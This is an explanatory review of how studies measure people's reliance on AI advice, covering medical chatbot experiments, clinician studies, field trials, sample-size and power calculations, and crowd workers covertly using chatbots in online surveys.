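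Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, such as the subject of the student's degree. For each scenario, the three doctors agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Their answer on conditions counted as right if it included at least one from the four doctors' list.

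The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to each model, and later had a language model play the patient.

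| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without a model | at most about 48% | no significant difference from people using a model |

The 48 per cent is an upper limit calculated from the published odds ratio. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people who used a model.

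The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, compared with 91 to 99 per cent of cases when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. Sixteen began with incomplete information, and in only seven of those did the user add more symptoms later. Two users described the same brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

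Participants then left out many of the relevant conditions that the models did mention. The models usually mentioned wrong conditions too, so these omissions weren't necessarily underreliance. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 per cent were right. Of the conditions that participants listed, 39 per cent were right, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. Participants first had to work out which suggestions to take seriously, and the usual measures of reliance don't capture that.

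The gap between people and models may also be smaller than it looks. Participants named only 1.3 conditions on average, and naming more raises the chance of a match. If the models gave longer lists when they answered alone, part of their advantage came from the scoring rule. Their advantage was much smaller on the course of action, where everyone gave a single answer. Someone who followed the recommendation a model made from the full scenario would still have been wrong 44 per cent of the time.

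Participants' opinions were again a poor guide to performance. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although it had not helped them choose a better course of action.

The participants were suitable for this study, but they were not ill. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that this left out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. When a chatbot asks where it hurts, a person with stomach pain can press on the sore spot, while a participant can only reread the text. But doctors wrote that text, and it may mention an important symptom that a patient might never notice. The study's success rates could therefore be lower or higher than those of real patients. The comparison between groups is more reliable because everyone worked from the same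 texts.

All three models are also several generations old. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic where fewer than 20 per cent of its users answered correctly.

### Language models as simulated participants

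If a language model could play the patient convincingly, researchers could test a medical chatbot quickly and without recruiting participants. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients did better than the human participants, especially at naming conditions. Researchers could not simply correct for this difference, because the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were not reliably hard for people. For choosing a course of action, people scored only two to three percentage points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated across scenarios.

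The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. If ten people each had an even chance of being right, they would all get the same result only about once in 500 tries. Repeating a simulation is therefore like asking one person the same question ten times, so using many simulated participants can give a false impression of precision.

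The researchers used only one model as the patient, with one set of instructions, so a better simulation may be possible. A patient instructed to forget symptoms or describe them vaguely might come closer to the human results. However, researchers would need human data to know how much the simulated patient should forget, and new data for a different task or population. Simulated users seem useful for finding faults in a chatbot before a study begins, but these results do not support using them to estimate how people will respond to it. The same objection applies when paid participants secretly have a chatbot answer for them.

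### Ten dental specialists and an unfamiliar task

*Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with ten dental specialists, three of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs, then saw the output of an AI that classified each lesion as cancer, an ulcer or an injury. The researchers wanted to compare a version that showed all of the AI's information at once with one that revealed it in steps.

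In interviews, the specialists objected to the task. One senior clinician said, "We don't actually work this way", and explained that a diagnosis also depends on whether the patient smokes, wears braces or is old. The experiment showed only the photograph, presented one case after another and required an immediate answer. The specialists said that in practice they would consult an AI mainly about difficult cases.

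Third, they objected to using accuracy as the measure of performance. They also cared about how confident they were and what would happen if they were wrong. As with the fraud analysts, accuracy did not reflect how serious each mistake was. A missed cancer can kill the patient, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary biopsy.

Turchi and colleagues cite an argument by Zhang and colleagues that experiments may produce overreliance by giving people an uninterrupted series of decisions. Their own results don't show such overreliance. The specialists' weight of advice was only 0.10 when they received all the information at once and 0.14 when they received it in steps, which suggests that they largely ignored the AI. Turchi and colleagues don't explain how they applied this numerical measure to a choice between diagnoses. With ten people, the difference between the two versions could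 easily be due to chance.

The interviews are better evidence because they identify information that specialists use and the experiment withheld, but they can't show how the results would change if it were included. Turchi and colleagues suggest displaying the patient's age, smoking history and medication beside the photograph, even if the AI can't use them. Specialists could then notice something the AI had missed, which seems to be how the most successful judges improved on a risk score.

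An image-only task can still be realistic if it matches a different part of the job. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) imitated a service in which doctors diagnose skin conditions from photographs that patients send in, often with little other information. The researchers recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians online for a small fee, and made the experiment enjoyable by telling them the right diagnosis after each image. About three quarters of both groups passed the attention check and completed at least ten images. Researchers can therefore sometimes recruit enough clinicians for a large online study, at least when it is short and the clinicians learn something from it.

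### Do clinicians resist wrong advice better than the public?

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians nearly the same task that members of the public had done in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025). Participants imagined treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

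The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
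| Drug worked: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Drug worked: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Drug useless: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped to hide the AI's mistake. They treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. A physician who counted only recoveries would think the labels were right. To discover the mistake, she had to compare the treated patients in the two groups. This effect can't explain the second experiment, where about 21 patients in each group would recover whatever the physician did.

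Members of the public had made the same errors. This is some evidence that medical training doesn't protect people from a misleading label, but the task gave physicians little chance to use their training. They had never heard of the disease, had no patient history, and could not examine anyone. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable in these conditions, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The participants also self-reported that they were physicians. The researchers asked them twice to confirm it, but this check would presumably have missed anyone willing to lie to get into the study.

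Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In their experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. When a language model explained the AI's prediction, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points if the prediction was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, whom the researchers describe as resilient.

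But the physicians had a much harder task. They had to name the disease themselves, with hundreds of possibilities, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. The public chose between two options and started at about 70 per cent. Wrong advice could not reduce the physicians' accuracy by much because it was already so low. Accuracy would also have stayed the same if a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one, even though she had followed bad advice.

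Xu and colleagues say that the two tasks are not directly comparable, and they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students were more often "deferential", which the researchers define as giving right answers only when the AI was right. This measure also depends on skill, so the students may have deferred more or may have known less. Someone with an 11.5 per cent chance of getting each image right would get two out of two wrong 78 per cent of the time without seeing any advice.

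*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared doctors with different levels of expertise on a task they all knew. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight real X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. The researchers told some doctors that the suggestions came from an AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

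Radiologists rejected the wrong advice more often than the other doctors did, but many still followed it on familiar material. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28 per cent rejected both, compared with 42 per cent and 17 per cent of the other doctors. The source of the advice made no clear difference to these decisions, although radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI.

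*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience had a similar effect. When a simulated AI gave wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The AI was right on the first ten cases and then wrong on 12 of 40, so the review warns against applying these figures directly to practice.

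Gaube and colleagues didn't ask for a diagnosis before showing the advice, so the advice may not have caused all of the accepted errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without AI. With AI, they gave 93 diagnoses that matched a wrong prediction, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without it. Only the other 12 changed from right to wrong, so counting all 93 as harm from the AI would exaggerate the harm almost eightfold.

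### Trials in working clinics

A trial with real patients can study the people who would use the AI, doing the task they would use it for. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns them about possible mistakes. In an early study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), physicians who reviewed the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. All the clinicians surveyed said it had improved their care.

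In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool helped patients. In 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. The trial covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other, a difference that was not significant. Reviewers who didn't know which group a clinician was in again judged the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans better.

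The trial is weak evidence that better decisions made no difference to patients. If the groups were equal in size, each had only about 100 treatment failures. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from almost a fifth fewer failures with the tool to over a third more, and the true range is wider because the outcomes of patients who share a clinician are not independent. Two weeks is also a short time in which to see a benefit. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Missing that diagnosis might not have caused a treatment failure within 14 days.

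The trial shows that ratings of clinicians' decisions, the kind of result most experiments report, can improve without a measurable gain for patients. Part of the improvement may also have come from clinicians with the tool writing fuller notes, since reviewers can judge only what a clinician has written down.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) adapted the two-step advice experiment to test whether clinicians accept a tool's good warnings and reject its bad ones, which failure rates can't show. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and rated both versions without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests were a further check for common conditions.

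This design measures reliance with real patients rather than notes alone. But the health workers knew that feedback would follow every draft, so they may have taken less care over the first version than if it were final. In that case, the comparison would overstate the feedback's usefulness.

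## How many participants are needed: five published calculations

Ten dental specialists can explain why a task feels wrong, but comparing two versions of an AI takes many more people. Researchers can easily recruit several hundred online, and they usually decide how many are enough with a power analysis. The result depends heavily on an effect size that they have to guess.

### How the calculation works

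Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Most researchers aim for 80 per cent, so they accept a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. They also choose a significance threshold, usually 0.05, which is how often the test would report an effect if there were none. Finally, they state the effect they want to detect. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. With the usual power and threshold, and two groups of equal size:

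people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The table assumes that participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

| Cohen's d | Difference in accuracy | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 points | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 points | 63 |
| 0.25 | 5 points | 252 |
| 0.125 | 2.5 points | 1,005 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, because the uncertainty in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of people. A researcher who overestimates the effect will therefore recruit too few. For example, one who expects a d of 0.5 and recruits 63 people per group has only a 29 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25.

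### Two studies with a default effect size

Studies with more than two groups often use Cohen's f, which compares the spread of the group averages with the spread of individual scores. With two groups of equal size, f is half of d. By convention, an f of 0.25 is a moderate effect.

He and colleagues used this default for their experiment with logic questions, which had four groups, with or without a tutorial and with or without explanations. Because they were testing four hypotheses, they divided the usual significance threshold by four, to 0.0125, and calculated that they needed 244 participants. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (*To Err Is AI!*, 2024) made the same assumption for an experiment on fake hotel reviews. With four groups, three hypotheses and a threshold of 0.017, they needed 230.

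In the logic experiment, accuracy on a batch of six questions had a standard deviation of about 20 points. An f of 0.25 would arise if, for example, two of the groups scored 10 points higher than the other two. Relative self-reliance, which depends on at most two questions per batch, had a standard deviation of about 45 points, so the same f would mean a gap of more than 20 points. With 249 people analysed, the experiment had 80 per cent power to detect a tutorial effect of about 9 points in accuracy or 19 in relative self-reliance. It would probably have missed a much smaller improvement that a bank might care about.

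The calculation also fitted only one of the four hypotheses. To test whether the tutorial improved reliance, He and colleagues compared scores before and after it among 87 people who had misjudged their own performance. Relative self-reliance rose from 0.29 to 0.52 among the 50 who had overrated themselves, but even this large change was not significant at the 0.0125 threshold. Among the 37 who had underrated themselves, it fell from 0.72 to 0.30.

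This comparison needed a control group of similar people who had not had the tutorial, and recruiting more participants would not have made up for the lack of one. Participants who overrated themselves had mostly done badly on the first batch of questions, and those who underrated themselves had mostly done well. Scores on so few questions depend partly on luck, so both groups would have moved back towards the average on the next batch even without the tutorial.

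In the hotel review experiment, three of the four groups practised correcting the AI's explanations and judging whether its advice was right, while the fourth saw the same reviews without feedback. The practice did not improve reliance, and average accuracy in the three groups fell from 67 to 63 per cent. He and colleagues also tested whether the order of the practice cases mattered. They found no significant effect, but saw partial support for one because 14 of the 60 people who saw the AI's best work first ended with more than 80 per cent accuracy, against 9 of the 59 who saw a random order. A study would need about 370 people per group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

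### An effect size with the wrong letter

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Half the participants saw how confident the AI was in its advice. The researchers reported assuming an effect of f = 0.6, which they called moderate and based on a pilot study, and calculated that they needed 90 people.

The reported effect size and sample size are inconsistent. In a comparison of two groups, an f of 0.6 equals a d of 1.2, far above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call large, and detecting it would take only about 24 people. Ninety is the correct number for a d of 0.6. The researchers probably entered the correct value and reported it under the wrong letter. If so, the mistake did not harm the study, but someone who copied the f into a new calculation could recruit only about a quarter of the people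 they needed.

With 94 valid participants, Ma and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 0.58 standard deviations or more. They found no significant difference in accuracy and concluded that showing the AI's confidence did not improve performance, at least in their setting. But they would have missed a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time, so the result rules out only a large benefit.

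### Simulating the experiment first

The simple formulas assume one score per person. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 24 judgements from each participant, about claims drawn from a pool of 240. In each trial, participants rated a claim, read an AI response and rated the claim again. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded, and every participant saw all six combinations. To choose a sample size, the researchers simulated the experiment:

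1. They fitted a statistical model to a pilot study with 57 people. The model allowed for differences between people.
2. They replaced the effects found in the pilot with target values that they considered plausible.
3. They generated artificial results for samples of 100 to 500 people.
4. They checked how often the analysis detected the effects at each sample size.

With 300 participants, power was above 80 per cent for every effect. This method suits repeated judgements better than a standard formula does, and it uses the pilot sensibly. A small pilot gives a rough idea of how much people vary, but its estimate of the effect can be far off.

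The required number of participants still depends on the target values, which were large. If a typical participant had a 20 per cent chance of switching to the AI's side, the assumed effect of confidence would raise it to about 36 per cent, and the assumed effect of detail to 31 per cent. Wu and colleagues did not explain why they expected effects of this size. If the true effects were half as large, the study would need roughly four times as many people for the same power.

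### Adding participants under a preregistered rule

Recruiting more people after a disappointing result and testing again raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose a researcher tests after 200 people, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise continues to 300 and tests again. If there is no effect, she will still get a significant result about 8 per cent of the time instead of 5. Each additional test raises this figure further.

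If a preregistration includes a rule for when to stop recruiting, readers can tell a planned increase in sample size from a search for significance. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) used such a rule in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Participants planned events such as a camping trip, and rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each one. In the first study, they could choose whether to see the AI's advice. The researchers recruited 200 people because 193 would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.20.

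In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive advice or not. A pilot with 35 valid participants had found that advice strongly changed the link between confidence in the AI before and after the task. The researchers calculated that 95 per cent power would require 35 people for an effect of that size and 112 for an effect half as large. They chose 200 to be cautious. They also preregistered that they would continue to 300 if the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, fell between 0.3 and 3. The result was in that range, so they continued recruiting.

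At 300 people, the main results had p-values of 0.028 for confidence in the AI and 0.042 for self-confidence. Because the rule allowed early stopping only if the evidence was fairly strong, it probably inflated false positives less than repeated significance tests would. But the final p-values were not adjusted for the earlier look at the data, and both are close enough to 0.05 that the effects need replication.

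The pilot was a poor guide to the size of the effect. It gave a t-value (the effect divided by its uncertainty) of 4.19. If the effect had been that large, 300 people should have produced a t-value of about 12, but they produced 2.2, which suggests an effect about a fifth as large as the pilot's. If that smaller estimate is right, an identical study with 300 people would detect the effect only about 60 per cent of the time, and reaching 80 per cent power would take about 490 people.

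### Exclusions

Researchers have to recruit more people than the calculation requires, because they will exclude some. Ma and colleagues report only their final number of participants, so the table covers the other four studies.

| Study | Required | Recruited | Excluded | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, logic questions | 244 | 314 | 65 | 249 |
| He and colleagues, hotel reviews | 230 | 324 | 90 | 234 |
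| Wu and colleagues | 300 | 320 | 16 | 304 |
| Colombatto and colleagues, second study | 200, then 300 | 334 | 34 | 300 |

Exclusions, like dropouts, can distort a result if they are more common in one group than another. People in the hotel review experiment found the practice with the AI's explanations mentally demanding, but each final group had 57 to 60 people, so there is no sign of a large imbalance.

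Wu and colleagues preregistered a more questionable rule, which excluded people who scored below 50 per cent on the factual claims. It accounted for ten of their 16 exclusions. The AI was always right about these claims, so participants who ignored it were more likely to score badly. If the researchers counted answers given after the advice, they removed some of the people it had influenced least. Ten people could not have changed the results much, but a preregistered rule can still be biased. Researchers can avoid this by excluding people for what they did before seeing any advice, or by reporting the results with and without the exclusions.

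### When each person gives one answer

Some of the most important events happen only once per participant. Someone who supervises automation can miss its first failure only once, because afterwards she knows that it can fail. Researchers then compare the share of people in each group who noticed. With the usual power and threshold, the sample size is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

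Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected in the two groups. Suppose that 50 per cent of people notice the first failure with one display and 30 per cent with another. The part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, and the squared difference is 0.04, so the study needs 91 people per group, or 182 in total. A difference of 20 percentage points is large in safety terms, yet few studies of professionals have that many participants.

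In the online maze with a cash bonus, 25 of 30 people used the robot again after good guidance, and 42 of 60 did after a failure. The gap of 13 percentage points was not significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a small rise in use after a failure to a fall of about 31 points. If the true gap is 13 points, the researchers would have needed about 155 people per group to detect it reliably. With the numbers they had, their chance of detecting it was only about 30 per cent. In the survival version, the gap was 45 points and the formula gives only 11 people per group, though it is less accurate for groups that small.

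A small sample can also be enough when nearly everyone does the same thing. All 26 people in the main building experiment followed the robot. To find the lowest true rate that fits this result, researchers look for the rate at which 26 out of 26 would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

p²⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.87

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion of people who follow the robot runs from 87 to 100 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that a large majority of similar volunteers would follow the robot in that situation. For each half of the experiment, which had 13 people, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 75 per cent.

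### More answers from the same people

Researchers can also collect more answers from each participant, but because one person's answers tend to be alike, this helps less than it seems to. For a comparison between groups, a standard formula converts the answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

independent answers = people × answers each ÷ [1 + (answers each − 1) × correlation]

The table assumes a correlation of 0.2, where the correlation measures how alike one person's answers are. In the nutrition experiment, 84 people gave 24 answers each.

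| | People | Answers each | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual design | 84 | 24 | 2,016 | 360 |
| Ten times as many answers each | 84 | 240 | 20,160 | 413 |
| Twice as many people | 168 | 24 | 4,032 | 720 |

With 84 people, the total could not exceed 420, however many more answers they gave. Extra answers are more useful when each person sees both versions of the AI, because general differences between people then cancel out.

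The same problem applies to cases. If every participant sees the same two AI errors, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to those errors, but it can't show whether the errors are typical. All participants in the event-planning studies planned the same four events. Wu and colleagues used 240 claims and accounted for differences between claims in their analysis, so their results are less likely to depend on a few unusual items.

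### Why interactions need larger samples

An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. For example, explanations might help novices more than experts. To test this, researchers estimate the effect in each group and compare the two estimates, so the comparison includes the uncertainty in both. The table again assumes a standard deviation of 20 points and equal numbers in every group.

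| Question | Effect to detect | Total sample |
|---|---|---|
| Do explanations help? | 10 points on average | 126 |
| Do they help novices but not experts? | 10 points against 0 | 504 |
| Do they help novices more than experts? | 10 points against 5 | 2,012 |

To find out whether an effect differs between crowd workers and professionals, researchers also have to test an interaction, and professional samples are rarely large enough for that. Finding a significant effect in a crowd sample and no significant effect in 25 pilots does not show that the two groups differ.

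### A large experiment on apartment prices

Large online samples have clear advantages for testing whether a popular idea is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, on whether people use a model better when they can see how it works.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a model. In the first experiment, 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers each received $2.50. Four groups had a model, which used either two or eight features and had its formula either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, these participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

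People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions significantly more closely when doing so would have helped them. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw a formula were less likely to correct these errors.

With about 250 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect differences as small as 0.25 standard deviations between two groups. When comparing everyone who saw a formula with everyone who used the model without one, it could detect differences as small as about 0.18. The lack of a clear benefit is therefore much more informative than a similar result from 94 people.

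Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also used the later experiments to look for reasons. The results were much the same with prices scaled down to the US average, so New York's high prices were not the cause. When participants gave an estimate before seeing the model, those who saw a formula corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the last experiment, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost removed the harm from showing the formula. They concluded that too much information had probably distracted people from the apartment. They had not predicted this, and they labelled a further analysis of the first two experiments unplanned.

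Even so, the finding about errors is based on very few cases. A study with thousands of participants can measure precisely how people respond to an apartment with too many bathrooms, but they may respond differently to other kinds of error.

### What hundreds of results show about effect sizes

Researchers can use earlier studies to choose a more realistic effect size. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

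A researcher who planned a study around the average effect of 0.64 would recruit 39 people per group. But the true effects varied widely, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.63, and sampling error explained only about 6 per cent of the variation between results. If the effects follow a bell curve, AI would give no benefit or do harm in about one case in six. The average also comes from comparing people who had an AI with people who had none. Most reliance researchers compare two ways of presenting an AI's advice, which is likely to produce a smaller difference. Finally, these results measure performance, which can improve even if people follow a good AI blindly.

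The benefit over working alone was 0.62 for crowd workers and 0.66 for other participants, and the difference was not significant. This is mildly reassuring for online research, but a rough calculation suggests that the benefit for crowd workers could still be anywhere from about 0.25 lower to 0.17 higher than for other participants. The two groups also did different tasks with different AI systems, which could hide a real difference between the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that some factors affecting performance interact, but had too few studies to test this.

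A newer analysis suggests the opposite. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. The average benefit over people alone was similar, at 0.53, but crowd workers benefited significantly less than other participants. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because they tested many overlapping features of the studies separately. Crowd workers may benefit less from generative AI, or researchers may give them tasks where it helps less.

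In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people working alone. One possible reason is that journals prefer significant results. With the 94 people in the income study, a difference had to reach about 0.41 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true effect. A researcher who bases a sample size on the effect in a small published study is therefore likely to recruit too few people.

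### A larger sample of the wrong people

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. In an invented example, loan officers follow wrong advice 20 per cent of the time and crowd participants 28 per cent. An online study of 100 people, each giving one answer, would typically produce a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 37 per cent, which includes the true rate for loan officers. With 10,000 people, the interval would be 27 to 29 per cent. This is a more precise estimate for crowd participants, but it excludes the true rate for loan officers, so anyone who applied it to them would be more confident in a wrong figure.

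The survey of 9,000 adults about aircraft identification had this problem. Only a much smaller study of West Point cadets showed how differently future officers respond to wrong advice.

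## AI-written answers on recruitment platforms

Sample-size formulas assume that the answers come from the people recruited. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, participants have been able to give a question to a chatbot and submit its answer. In a study of reliance, a participant who does this is taking advice from an AI that the researchers don't know about. The nutrition task, the robot mazes and the apartment-price experiments predate ChatGPT, so they don't have this problem, but more recent experiments may. Haduong and Smith had to reject AI-written answers in their fake-review experiment.

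### A survey about drones on two platforms

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried to measure how often participants use AI in an ordinary survey. They wrote questions about drones and privacy, some multiple-choice and some open-ended, and recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025. Everyone had an approval rating above 98 per cent. The five-minute version paid $1.25. With participants' consent, the researchers recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who did at least one of the following:

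- copied ten or more words from the survey and pasted ten or more words from elsewhere
- pasted text at least as many times as there were open-ended questions
- pasted a trace of a chatbot, such as the words "Ask ChatGPT" from its menu
- said at the end that they had used AI.

| Platform | Version of the survey | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | Ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
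| Prolific | Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | Five minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, by a different method |

The 8 per cent figure for Prolific represents four people, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 19 per cent. The Prolific samples were also too small to test the countermeasures. The request not to use AI may have worked, but the fall from four people to none was not statistically significant. Detecting even a halving of AI use, from 8 to 4 per cent, would take about 550 people per group.

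On Mechanical Turk, the interval runs from about 70 to 93 per cent, so chance can't explain the gap between the platforms. However, 41 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of the 49 may have been working together, or been the same person using several accounts.

Disabling copy and paste seems to have reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, but researchers had relied mainly on pasting to detect AI use, so the percentages with and without pasting are not comparable. Data quality did not improve. About 29 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Fourteen per cent of the records contained no keystrokes, probably because these participants had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

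### Errors in the detection rules

Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who had used AI. Their rules would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer and would wrongly flag someone who wrote every answer in a word processor. Two wrongly flagged people would account for half of the estimate on Prolific but would barely change the estimate on Mechanical Turk.

Looser rules would produce many more false alarms, because people copy text for many reasons, such as looking up a word. Across the four versions that allowed pasting, 31 per cent of participants copied or pasted something at least once. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot study in which 45 per cent did.

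Asking participants whether they used AI is not enough either. None of the Prolific participants admitted using it, not even those the rules had flagged. In an earlier experiment by Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro, reported in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, strict rules flagged 31 people, and 11 of them admitted it.

That experiment gave a clearer test of countermeasures because it had 720 Prolific workers summarise medical abstracts, a task they could easily give to AI. When workers faced no restrictions, a trained classifier estimated that 27.6 per cent of the summaries came from AI. The estimate fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image. Asking them only to use their own words had no clear effect. Workers who received the direct request also kept fewer of the abstract's key terms,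 even in summaries classified as human, so a countermeasure can change how honest participants do the task.

### How common AI use is across ordinary studies

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these detection problems by obtaining participants' chat histories. They matched the ChatGPT records of 408 Prolific workers with the times the workers had done studies, and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 1 per cent contained such help. The rate did not clearly rise over time.

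The rate could still be much higher in particular studies. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT in a study at least once, but few did it often, and many studies give people little reason to. The 1 per cent could also be too low for Prolific as a whole, because three quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have, or too high, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

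About half of the submissions that used AI did so for a choice, rating or other restricted answer, which is how most advice experiments collect decisions. Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended answers, so it doesn't cover these. Workers also used ChatGPT more in longer and better-paid studies, so a bonus for accuracy may encourage participants to consult a chatbot instead of thinking harder.

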